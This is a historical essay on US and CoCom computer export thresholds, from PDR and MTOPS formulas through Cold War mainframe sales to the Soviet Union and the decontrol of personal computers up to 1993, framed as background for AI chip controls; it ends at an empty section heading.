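# US export thresholds for computers, from CoCom to MTOPS, and what they suggest for AI chip controls

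## What a computer performance threshold does and when it can work

A computer performance threshold is a computing speed above which a government reviews an export before it leaves the country. The United States and its allies set such thresholds during the Cold War to keep fast computers from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Export control is arguably the earliest and longest-lived American computer policy issue, according to the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997). Ordinary hardware kept passing the thresholds, and governments kept raising them. They also changed how they measured computer performance in 1990 and 2006. Since October 2022, the United States has applied related thresholds to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

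### Licenses, CoCom and Wassenaar

Computers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civil and military applications. The US government restricts their export according to performance instead of banning it. In *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the Commerce Department's control list, the threshold in 2001 was 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, a unit explained below). An exporter could ship a computer at or below that speed without a license to most of the world, but not to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. Exporting a faster computer required either a license or a "license exception". *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, describes a license exception as a standing permission that an exporter invokes by certifying that the sale meets its conditions.

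Approval could also come with conditions. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) describe the safeguards for the fastest machines: round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited what the computer was doing, and limits on who could use it. They claim only modest effects for a refusal. A country that cannot buy openly may still get a computer, but it pays more and waits longer, does without the vendor's training and support, risks detection, or falls back on a worse technical approach.

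A US export control does little good if another country sells the same machine. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods and met regularly, and the committee could block a member's export. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries the controls should target.

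CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a much looser body. Members maintain common lists and report their transfers twice a year, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and the others cannot overturn them. If one member refuses a sale, another may make it. The effect of a threshold on a Wassenaar list therefore depends on which governments choose to enforce it.

The United States controlled computer exports because fast computers have military uses. President George H. W. Bush told Congress in 1992 that they mattered for codebreaking, strategic defense and anti-submarine warfare, and his press secretary had named nuclear weapons and missiles the year before. Speed matters in codebreaking because a key that takes a week to find may be worthless to someone who needed it within a day, and in submarine detection because a crew may have only seconds.

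Nuclear weapons are a less clear case. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that American scientists designed the first ones with slide rules. A useful simulation of a nuclear explosion draws on data from real tests, which few countries have. Fast computers therefore help most in countries that already have this data, where simulations can replace some later tests and make progress harder to detect.

### Putting a number on a computer

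CoCom's measure until 1990 was the processing data rate (PDR), in millions of bits per second. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called it "essentially a bit processing rate". The calculation starts from the number of bits in the computer's instructions and in the numbers they act on, then divides by the time the instructions take. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) give the formula for whole-number arithmetic:

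PDR = (0.85a + 0.15m + 0.55n) / (0.85t₁ + 0.15t₂)

Here a and m are the lengths in bits of an addition and a multiplication instruction, n is the length of the shortest number the machine works on (counted as at least 16 bits), and t₁ and t₂ are the times for an addition and a multiplication in microseconds. Suppose a hypothetical computer does only whole-number arithmetic, with 32-bit instructions and 16-bit numbers, and takes 0.5 microseconds to add and 2 to multiply. Its PDR is 40.8 divided by 0.725, or about 56 million bits per second. If its instructions were 48 bits long and the timings stayed the same, its PDR would rise to about 78 million, though it would do no more arithmetic.

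Lawrence found a worse problem in how the rules treated several processors working together. The rules added together the rates of processors that shared a memory, after multiplying all but the fastest by 0.75, but assessed processors with separate memories individually. Under a 1987 rule for exports to China, a machine with sixteen processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and with its own small memory, could pass. A machine with two of the same processors sharing one larger memory was rated at 154 million and failed, although it had far less capacity for useful work.

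In June 1990 CoCom adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS. The method in *Category 4* has three steps:

1. Find how many operations per second each arithmetic unit can perform at its theoretical best.
2. Multiply by a factor for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The factor is 1/3 + W/96, where W is the word length, so a 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts for two thirds.
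3. Add the units together, with a discount for every unit after the first.

Suppose a processor has a single arithmetic unit that completes one 64-bit addition every 0.005 microseconds. That is 200 million operations per second, the word-length factor is 1, and the CTP is 200 MTOPS. Put four of these processors in one box with a shared memory and the CTP is 200 + 3 × 0.75 × 200, or 650. Put them in four separate boxes on an office network and the rule does not add them up at all, so the exporter has four computers of 200 MTOPS each. With a threshold at 500, the single box needs a license and the four boxes do not. (Total processing performance, the measure for AI chips since 2022, likewise combines speed with word length.)

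Whether those four boxes can do the work of the single one depends on memory and on communication between processors, which CTP hardly measures. A processor that waits for data does not reach its theoretical speed, but the formula has no term for how much memory a computer has or how fast it delivers data. The formula does reduce the score for slow data channels in some cases, but for processors of more than 50 MTOPS the rule waived that reduction up to the twelfth unit. A slow connection therefore did not lower the score of a small machine with fast processors. This matters little for a job that splits into independent pieces, but a great deal for a weather forecast, where the processors must keep exchanging results.

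The formula does not include software. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, examined a parallel computer that Intel had built largely from standard parts. Intel had put hundreds of person-years into the programs that managed it, and they wrote that the hardware was "all but useless" without them. *High Performance Computers* (Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, 1999) similarly said that the usefulness of linked commodity processors for some applications depended on the programmer's skill and the connecting software.

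Some of this crudeness was deliberate. The designers of CTP wanted a simple figure that did not depend on software or the customer's purpose, and exporters could calculate it from the specifications. As a result, very different computers could get the same score. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), systems built from cheap microprocessors had come to rate the same under CTP as specialized high-end machines of greater military significance, which is why the government moved to adjusted peak performance (APP).

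### Three premises

A better formula would still leave open whether there should be a threshold at all. *Building on the Basics* gives the clearest account of what has to be true for one to make sense. Its authors reduced the policy to three premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them people can solve these problems badly or not at all.
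- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such problems.
- The computers have features that make control practicable.

Even a perfectly enforced control on high-performance computers achieves nothing if ordinary computers can handle every important problem, or if the countries in question cannot use the results. The study's example of the second case is a state that could design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer but has no industry capable of building the aircraft.

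A threshold fails in a different way when the computers themselves cannot be controlled. The reason for the control may be as good as ever, but the control can no longer work. Exporters still fill in forms and lose sales, and the authors thought that such rules also damage the credibility of export controls in general.

The authors believed there was a strong case for all three premises during the Cold War. They also knew of few cases in that period in which countries of concern covertly acquired and used Western high-performance computers. That second point is weaker than it looks, because a successful covert purchase usually leaves no public record.

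### The lower bound and the minimum requirement

The premises can guide the choice of a threshold once they are expressed as numbers. The first number is the lower bound of controllability, which is the performance of the best computer that a denied country can get despite the controls, by buying it abroad or building it at home. A threshold below this level restricts computers that the country can already get.

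The lower bound is partly a matter of judgment. A vendor knows where a dozen room-sized supercomputers are when its own engineers install them, but it soon loses track of small machines that dealers sell by the thousand, that owners resell after two or three years, and that customers can upgrade by plugging in more processors. Companies gave Goodman and colleagues estimates ranging from about 200 to several thousand for the number of installations at which tracking becomes difficult. People also disagree about how much trouble and expense a control is worth, which affects what they are willing to call uncontrollable.

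The second number is the task's minimum requirement, the least computing power with which somebody can do it usefully. This often depends on how soon the answer is needed, as with the codebreaker's key. The authors asked people who worked on each application which computer was the least powerful they could manage with, then looked up its CTP. This is a sensible start, but it gives the minimum for an American specialist with American software and deadlines. A foreign laboratory might accept slower answers, or it might need a more powerful machine because its programs are worse.

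On a chart of computing power over time, the lower bound is a line that rises as ordinary computers improve. Each task hangs above it like a stalactite (the authors' image), with its tip at the minimum computing power it requires. The tip drifts downward over time because better algorithms and system software get the same result from less computing. A valid threshold has to lie above the line and below the tip of at least one task worth denying.

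A hypothetical case shows how the gap closes between the performance a military use needs and the performance a denied country can get. A navy's method for picking a quiet submarine out of ocean noise needs at least 6,000 MTOPS to give an answer in time. The best computer a denied country can get runs at 1,000 MTOPS, and this figure doubles every two years. Better algorithms cut the 6,000 MTOPS requirement by a tenth each year.

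| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Minimum requirement (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,900 |

At the start, the government could choose any threshold between 1,000 and 6,000. Suppose it chooses 3,000. Soon after year 3, the lower bound passes that level, and exporters need licenses to sell computers that the denied country can already obtain. Raising the threshold to 4,000 would still protect the task for some months. Just before year 4, the two bounds meet, and after that no threshold can keep the other navy from using this method of detection. If the algorithms had not improved, the control would have lasted a little over five years.

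If everything else worked, the control delayed this task by about four years. Keeping the threshold at 3,000 after that does not prolong the delay. Raising it is not a concession as far as this task is concerned, because the control had already stopped preventing the task before the increase.

The government might want to deny other countries a second task, one that requires at least 20,000 MTOPS. It can then raise the threshold and keep the controls in place. There are usually some such tasks, because engineers who get faster computers run finer simulations and take on problems that nobody could attempt before. But a new task has to matter enough to be worth denying to anyone. A simulation with twice the resolution does not automatically qualify, and a government that wants to keep its threshold has some incentive to conclude that it does.

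Even when many tasks demand powerful computers, the policy can fail without a wide gap between the most powerful computers in existence and the most powerful ones that nobody can control, since a threshold has to fit between them. *Building on the Basics* describes how that gap might narrow as manufacturers stop making unique machines from proprietary technology and start assembling large ones from building blocks that anyone can buy. A country under the controls could then buy the blocks and try to assemble them itself.

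## Mainframes and the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1983

For most of the Cold War, the most powerful computers were far faster than those anyone could buy unnoticed, which left a wide gap in which to set a threshold. The most powerful computers were mainframes, room-sized machines that a few companies built in small numbers. Their owners also depended on the vendor for spare parts, system software and the engineers who understood them. Under these conditions, export controls on computers should have worked if they could work at all.

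The United States also had influence over other countries' mainframe sales, because foreign mainframes often contained American parts. International Computers Limited (ICL), which brought together nearly all of Britain's computer makers in 1968, used components from Motorola, Fairchild and other American firms. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, describes how the American government used those components to delay British sales.

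### The Soviet decision to copy

In the late 1950s Soviet computer scientists were serious rivals to their Western colleagues, but Soviet industry struggled to mass-produce advanced machines. By 1966 Soviet planners wanted a family of compatible computers, from small to large. IBM already sold such a family, the System/360.

On December 30, 1967, the Communist Party and the Council of Ministers passed a resolution to spread such computers across the economy, using imported machines and expertise where necessary. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) treats the resolution as the moment when the Soviet Union tied its computing to Western designs. Importing looked both cheap and feasible. Premier Alexei Kosygin had told a Party congress the year before that buying foreign patent rights would save hundreds of millions of rubles in research. IBM had already sold computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia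 and Hungary, and Moscow expected its allies to obtain technology that Soviet industry could not buy. But IBM would not help the Soviet Union build its own System/360, so Soviet engineers had to work out the design themselves.

Cappiello argues that the loosening of Western controls in the mid-1960s helped cause this decision. If she is right, the controls harmed Soviet computing partly by allowing some exports, because the prospect of legal imports persuaded the Soviet leadership to neglect its own designers. Her evidence is mostly that the decision came after the loosening. The planners also wanted a compatible family of computers quickly, and would have wanted one under any export rules.

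A copy lags behind the original because work on it can start only once the original exists. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, cites the historian Chris Miller's point that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production plant, the technology had advanced. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister responsible for the computer industry, warned that the System/360 was already obsolete when his colleagues chose it. He resigned in 1970, partly over that choice.

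The damage to native design is harder to measure. Funding for independent research shrank and some researchers left the field. Sergei Lebedev, one of the founders of Soviet computing, had opposed the imports from the start. The armed forces kept their own projects, but in deeper secrecy and further from the civilian engineers who might have learned from them. Cappiello concedes, however, that Soviet designers were unlikely to catch up with the West on their own, so the alternative the country gave up in 1967 was uncertain.

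### Britain's slower machines

Two years later, ICL apparently still thought the Soviets had not settled on which Western computer to copy. In the winter of 1969 its chairman, John Wall, came back from Moscow believing that he could persuade them to base their new machines on ICL's System 4 instead of IBM's computers. He told the British government to expect orders of £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. But he first needed CoCom's approval for two computers, one of them for Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted "maximum pressure" on the Americans, and wanted ministers to consider exporting the machines anyway if Washington refused. The known sales were smaller than Wall had predicted. RAND put one sale of four System 4 installations at nearly $5.7 million.

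Britain and the United States already had an understanding that Britain could export all but the most powerful computers, though none of the know-how for making them, and that the United States would not hold back the components. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the Americans let Britain sell its slower machines to keep it in CoCom, but kept strict control of the faster ones. In practice, the two governments disagreed about what the understanding allowed.

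The disagreement peaked in 1970, when the United States vetoed the sale of two ICL computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov because of their American parts. Wilson's successor, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon in person, reminding him of his remark that such a sale meant much more to the smaller British economy than to the American one. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection. The two machines were worth over £5 million, according to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, and the contract would include conditions to keep their use peaceful. In return, Britain had to support "tight controls" on computers at the next review of CoCom's list.

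British manufacturers complained more generally that the list changed too slowly. One warned that CoCom would still be restricting integrated circuits "when they are as common as lamps or other everyday commodities". In the Stanford study's terms, he was describing a control that stays in place after the lower bound of controllability has passed it. In the 1960s this was a problem with components but not yet with large computers.

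### How officials judged a sale

Ahead of CoCom's 1974 review of its computer rules, the Nixon administration decided to raise its main threshold from a PDR of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. The order appears in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), a file the agency has since released. Below the new threshold, CoCom would automatically approve a sale after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer and the purpose. The buyer would also have to promise peaceful use and access to the site. The seller would have to visit every month, or every quarter for smaller machines, and report on how the buyer was using the computer. Above the threshold, officials would decide case by case and approve only "demonstrably peaceful applications".

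*Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (Ellsworth, 1975) shows what a case-by-case decision involved. Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the secretary of commerce a report by officials from five agencies with his letter. IBM wanted to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, which was planning for 11 million travelers in 1978. The system would start with one computer, with a PDR of 14.8 million. About a year later IBM would add a larger one with a PDR of 43 million, a third above the threshold, and eventually replace the first computer with a second large one.

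The PDR prompted the review but played little part in the reasoning. The officials were worried about spare capacity. A reservation system has to cope with its busiest hour, so it has computing power left over for most of the day. Intourist's two computers could also run separately, so somebody could use the standby machine for military work while the other handled hotel bookings. An outside observer would be very unlikely to notice.

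The officials considered disabling the machines' floating-point arithmetic, which weapons design needs, but every method would either cost IBM too much or be easy for Soviet engineers to undo. So they recommended that Intourist get 24 disk drives at first instead of 48, and that IBM train as few Soviet staff as possible and teach them only what the job required. They thought these limits, with regular inspections, would be reasonably effective against any significant military use. They found no safeguard against the KGB, whose interest in travelers' movements overlapped with the system's purpose.

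More than seven years after the decision to copy, those disk drives were two generations ahead of anything the Soviets were known to be making. The officials considered the sale a matter of policy and made no recommendation, but Ellsworth had "serious doubts". The government had already approved a comparable system for the airline Aeroflot, and he thought another approval would set a precedent the United States could not reverse.

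The Control Data Corporation, whose Cyber computers were among the fastest of the time, had mixed results under the same system. Under President Ford, it sold Cyber machines to Soviet industry. In October 1976, Ford approved the sale of a Control Data system to China, although the sale did not meet the safeguards in the 1974 order. His secretary of state thought the sale served American foreign policy, and his secretary of defense thought that, under special conditions, it would add little to Chinese military power. Phenomenal World (2021) describes how Romania's government worked with Control Data on printers and disk drives, partly in the hope of later buying a Cyber for oil exploration. Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department would support that sale.

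President Carter then refused a license for the Cyber 76, a $13 million machine that the Soviet Union wanted for a United Nations weather-forecasting program. Control Data had promised that its own technicians would run the computer and that its software would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Time magazine reported that this did not reassure scientists at the Defense Department, who knew that the United States was using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to decipher intercepted codes and analyze the tracks of Soviet submarines. A computer that could forecast the world's weather could presumably do the same work for the Soviet Union.

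Other refusals had little to do with computing. Carter canceled the sale of a computer system that the Soviet news agency TASS wanted for the 1980 Moscow Olympics, and JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* attributes his decision to the recent trials of dissidents and American reporters. President Reagan canceled further sales. Lind and Mastanduno note that both presidents used export restrictions to respond to Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. The refusals therefore don't reliably show which computers the government considered dangerous.

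### Machines that went east anyway

Soviet buyers also obtained Western computers illegally. A common method, according to Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions*, was to set up a dummy company with Western partners, buy a machine legally and then smuggle it into the Soviet Union.

The best figures on diversion come from a summary in the CIA's file of 51 Commerce Department investigations from the mid-1970s. Eighteen involved computers or related equipment. Most of the diversions took place in Western Europe, after the goods had left the United States under a valid license. In 46 cases, goods on CoCom's list had reached communist countries or were on their way there. These goods were worth about $9.5 million in total, less than the price of a single Cyber 76, so they cannot have included many of the largest computers.

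These are only the cases the department knew about, and it had no systematic way of uncovering deliberate diversion. Three employees had to review 2,324 intelligence reports in one year, and more than half of the department's cases began with a tip from industry. In 1982 a CIA official told Congress that the Soviets had illegally acquired "hundreds of millions of dollars" of equipment for designing and making microelectronics. If he was right, the earlier investigations had caught very little of the traffic in smaller goods. The investigations are better evidence about mainframes, because a vendor who visits every month will notice when one is missing.

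In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Galeev and Sastry single out two smuggling cases: semiconductor equipment that the Bruchhausen ring shipped between 1977 and 1980, and a VAX computer in 1983. They write that both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but they do not connect either shipment to a particular weapon. They also call the VAX a supercomputer, but it was a mid-sized machine, much slower than the fastest American computers of 1983 and much easier to move.

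### Did the controls work?

The evidence suggests that the controls worked for the largest computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that control of the most powerful machines had been effective, and they knew of only a few covert acquisitions, which is consistent with the small sums in the Commerce Department's cases. In August 1990 Control Data received a license to sell the Soviet Union six mainframes for work on nuclear reactor safety. The company described them as the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). Soviet industry had not closed the gap by itself either. A joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences in 1991 found that Soviet manufacturing had not reached the level of the Intel 386, introduced in 1985.

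Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless argue that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, though most of their evidence concerns goods other than computers. Their best-known case is the sale of computer-controlled milling machines by Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which allowed a Leningrad shipyard to make quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry add that the suppliers kept the software up to date on Soviet premises. A buyer's dependence on its vendor is therefore no safeguard when the vendor willingly takes part in an illegal sale.

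The other half of their case concerns chips. American and West German firms helped the Soviets build their most advanced semiconductor plant. The Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted stricter controls at the time, so it had a reason to make the leaks look serious. Its estimate is also hard to reconcile with the finding of 1991. If Soviet industry had been catching up that quickly, it should have been able to match a six-year-old processor by then, unless the gap had widened again.

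So CoCom quite possibly kept supercomputers out of the Soviet Union but let in milling machines and chip-making equipment. The two verdicts are also closer than they sound, because they differ mainly over what counts as success. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but add that enforcement was its weak point and that its results may have been mixed. Lind and Mastanduno say that CoCom clearly failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, since it remained one for four decades. They accept that the controls plausibly helped if the aim was to preserve a Western lead.

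Lind and Mastanduno also argue that CoCom's list grew until its members could no longer enforce it or no longer wanted to. In their account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. In the 1970s members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed for tighter limits even on personal computers, and CoCom did not settle the issue until its 1984 agreement.

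The exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because CoCom knew about these sales and could attach conditions to them, and because exceptions were the normal way to sell mainframes. Open defiance is stronger evidence. France let its national computer company build machines in Romania without CoCom's approval. Toshiba at first turned down its Soviet customers but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

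Even where the controls held, they may not explain why Soviet computing was so far behind. Time reported Western estimates of a lag of three to ten years, depending on the type of technology. The industry employed some 300,000 people and had received $10 billion between 1970 and 1975, so money was evidently not the main shortage. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting new technology put those quotas at risk. Secrecy kept specialists from talking to colleagues at other plants, even about work that was not secret. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that agencies bid against one another for the same Western equipment, so a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

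Lind and Mastanduno conclude from evidence of this kind that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. That seems right for the economy as a whole, but the two causes are hard to separate in computing. Much of what Soviet users lacked was practical knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside those who already have it. The American rules withheld this knowledge. The 1974 order restricted production technology and programming services, and the Intourist report called for IBM to train as few people as it could. When a Soviet institute failed to make good use of an imported computer, both Soviet management and the terms of the sale may have contributed.

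Russian testimony does not settle the question. Perle (2002), who pushed for strict controls as a Pentagon official under Reagan, recalls visiting an aircraft plant near Moscow where the Russians freely told him how important Western technology had been to them. He takes this as proof that the controls were right. What the Russians told him suggests that the technology was worth denying, but it also means that the Soviets had been getting it.

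The closest thing to a measurement is a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Defense Department, that the controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own work, and the CIA reported soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, wrote that the Soviet Union could already do the West fatal damage and that CoCom was only making it "marginally more expensive for them". Some American officials wanted the added expense to be large, with the Soviets spending heavily to build their own high-end computers.

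## Personal computers and workstations pass their thresholds, 1984 to 1994

Export controls on mainframes worked because a few companies built a small number of machines and knew where each one was. By 1984 manufacturers were making personal computers (PCs) by the million. Over the next ten years, ordinary computers passed two thresholds. Exporters could ship computers below the lower threshold to communist countries without a license. Computers above the higher one counted as supercomputers, and buyers in most of the world had to accept security conditions to get them.

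### The 1984 agreement

In July 1984, after trying for a decade, CoCom's members agreed in Paris on new computer rules. European governments wanted to sell larger mainframes to the Soviet bloc, while the Pentagon wanted controls on small computers, especially rugged ones that an army could use in the field. *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* (Getler, 1984) reports that both got some of what they wanted and that many common desktop computers would be exempt from the controls. An administration official told Getler that the United States could not "impose overwhelming restraints on items that are being produced in the millions".

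*Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) describes how the treatment of larger computers depended on their PDR. A member government could approve a computer with a PDR between 5 and 15 million bits per second by itself, as long as it reported its sales to CoCom every month. Between 28 and 48 million, CoCom had 30 days to review the sale and would lean toward approval if the buyer seemed suitable. Above 48 million, all 15 members had to agree to the sale.

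The new figure, 48, was 50 percent higher than the 32 that the Nixon administration had chosen ten years earlier. Some of IBM's 4300 mainframes fell below it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). Pentagon officials called 48 a "red line" beyond which sales would effectively stop. Commerce Department officials replied that CoCom had rejected the idea of a red line and that sales above 48 would only get closer scrutiny. The disagreement was mostly about wording, because the United States could veto any sale above that level.

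Little trade depended on any of this. In 1983 American companies had sold the Soviet bloc just $13 million worth of computers.

### Which PCs went free in 1985

The United States put the agreement into effect on January 1, 1985. To be exported without a license, a computer had to have a PDR below 2 and no more than 1.15 million bits of memory, or about 140 kilobytes (Lachica 1985, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*).

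People at the time disagreed about which PCs met them. The Commerce official responsible for export administration named the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80. Schrage (1984), in *Computer Export Rules Due*, expected the Commodore 64 to be decontrolled as well, and Apple's Macintosh and IBM's PC-AT to stay controlled. But when CoCom raised the limit in 1987, Sanger (1987) wrote in *Computer Export Bar Is Eased* that ordinary PCs could go to the Soviet Union without a license for the first time. He added that a PDR of 2 excluded most machines more powerful than a pocket calculator or a video game console.

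The IBM PC had a PDR of about 5.2 and every Macintosh was above 6.5, so both needed a license however little memory they had. A home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory used less than half of the memory allowance, and the simplest ones were also slow enough to meet the PDR limit. The Apple II's processor, for example, had no multiplication instruction and had to multiply by repeated addition, which would have kept its PDR low. So in 1985 the rule freed simple home computers but not the IBM PC, the standard office machine. Sanger was right about the IBM PC but apparently overlooked the Apple II.

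A low PDR did not guarantee that a computer could be exported freely. The rule also contained restrictions on the user's ability to reprogram a computer, and an industry adviser warned that the outcome would depend on how licensing officials interpreted them. When Mann asked whether computers with a PDR between 5 and 15 could be exported freely, the acting assistant secretary of commerce asked in reply whether the machine was rugged and whether it had a hard disk, among other things.

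Exporters could get licenses for the IBM PC, but the process was slow. *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987) reported that any order for more than ten had to go to CoCom in Paris, while Taiwanese and Singaporean companies sold equivalent machines freely. American officials stopped resisting a change when they saw that the Soviets were getting copies of the IBM PC anyway, usually through Taiwan and Hong Kong. The limit was due to rise to a PDR of 6.5 in September 1987, which would put the IBM PC and its successor, the XT, below it, but IBM had already stopped making both.

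### Why officials could not control a PC

In December 1988 a National Research Council committee chaired by Seymour Goodman, who later led the Stanford study, gave the State Department a general explanation for such cases. It concluded that many computer products had become commodities and were therefore "effectively uncontrollable". Reppert (1988), in *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*, wrote, a little more strongly, that the controls on many components and systems had become "virtually unenforceable".

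Goodman also chaired a later panel that turned the idea into a test. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), a computer becomes a commodity when at least six of these eight statements are true:

- Manufacturers around the world have made at least 1 million of them.
- One costs less than $25,000.
- At least two countries outside CoCom produce it.
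- Buyers can get it in several ways, for example from chain stores or in lots of 100 or more.
- Another product can do similar work.
- It takes up less than a cubic meter.
- Anyone can buy it without special qualifications.
- It needs no maintenance, or companies other than the manufacturer can provide it.

The panel's example was a PC with Intel's 80286 processor, the "286". Companies had made well over a million of these PCs, many dealers sold and repaired them, and some cost little more than $1,000.

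Each of these properties removed something the mainframe controls had relied on. No government could inspect a million sites, and a smuggler could put a PC in the back of a car. If an American company refused an order, a Taiwanese company could fill it, and Taiwan had no obligation to CoCom. Chain stores did not ask customers what they would do with their purchases. Buyers who could get repairs anywhere had no reason to stay on good terms with the manufacturer.

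Enforcement was difficult even for less common machines. In 1986 a West German supplier shipped 40 graphics workstations to a Belgian distributor, who moved them to Vienna on the way to the Soviet bloc. American officials broke up the scheme, apparently after a tip, but most of the equipment got through, according to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*. The Pentagon claimed that, with the right software, such workstations could help design nuclear weapons.

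Soviet industry still lagged despite access to Western PCs. The 1988 committee estimated that communist countries trailed by as much as five to ten years in most areas of computing, partly because they were poor at manufacturing. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (Markoff 1988) reports that Soviet designers who visited the United States that summer were only then working on prototypes of 32-bit processors. American companies had been producing such chips since 1984, and shops sold computers containing them for less than $2,000. Stephen Bryen, who ran the Defense Department's export control office, had told Sanger a year earlier that "the Russians don't want to buy machines, they want to build machines". Roughly in line with this view, the committee wanted the government to free commodities from export controls, at least for trade among CoCom members, and to concentrate on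 supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips.

Controls on PCs mainly hurt trade with friendly countries. An Apple official said the company could count its Soviet sales on two hands. But a European manufacturer that put American chips in its products needed extensive paperwork to resell them, and European executives often told Goodman that their companies bought Japanese chips instead.

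### From the 286 to the core list

In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that exporters could sell 286-class PCs to the Soviet bloc without a license. He relied on an official finding of "foreign availability," meaning that buyers could get equivalent goods from other countries. His department had counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. According to Physics Today, department sources said the 1988 report had influenced him.

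Defense Secretary Richard Cheney publicly objected the next day that the decision would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess". The Pentagon had already kept laptops out of the announcement. But some European governments wanted to lift controls on much more, and the final order in August included laptops and more powerful desktop models, up to IBM's PS/2 Model 50. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) notes that exporters still had to ship complete systems, so that nobody could buy the components separately for other uses. Computers with Intel's newer 80386 processor stayed under control, as did Apple's Macintosh II, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*.

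Cheney's objection was more reasonable than it may look now. An army that can smuggle in a few hundred PCs does not have the same capability as one that can order a hundred thousand openly. The foreign availability procedure was supposed to account for this by testing whether other countries could supply a "sufficient quantity". But the National Academies' panel found that the government had no satisfactory definition of that phrase, and that each agency interpreted it to suit its own concerns.

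Still, the number of vendors suggests that the Soviets could have bought in bulk if they had the money. Production inside the Soviet Union was also planned. In 1988 a British company, Simon-Carves, signed a $450 million contract for a plant in Soviet Armenia that might make 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. The United States asked Britain to submit the contract to CoCom, but Britain refused.

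In May 1990 the United States proposed to free all computers up to a PDR of 275 from export controls, about 42 times the 1987 limit. Civilian buyers would get favorable treatment up to 550, which was the limit for sales to China. The White House (1990) expected this to free most off-the-shelf PCs and allow some mainframe sales to banks and airlines.

Improvements in hardware explain only part of the increases of 1990 and 1991. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had just fallen, and the White House said it had reviewed the controls to reflect the changes there and in the Soviet Union. It wanted new democracies to have technology they badly needed, and it also cited PCs that were "readily available throughout the world anyway." These increases are therefore weaker evidence that the controls had become unenforceable than the increase of 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had barely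 begun and officials openly cited the difficulty of enforcement.

In June 1990 CoCom cut its list of controlled goods by a third. In May 1991 it agreed to halve the remaining controls, leaving what it called the core list. The White House (1991) announced that most of the computers the United States exported would no longer be subject to CoCom controls. Hubbard (1991) reported in *Soviet Turmoil May Delay Sale of High-End Products* that the decontrolled computers would include PCs with 33-megahertz Intel 486 processors. The attempted coup in Moscow that August led some American officials to argue for postponing the change.

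By January 1993, MTOPS had replaced PDR as the unit of measurement, and exporters needed no license for computers below 12.5 MTOPS. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) equates that limit with a 33-megahertz 486 that "a serious amateur" could buy for about $1,000. Two years earlier, the National Academies' panel had classed 486 machines as high-end PCs that were not yet commodities.

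### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

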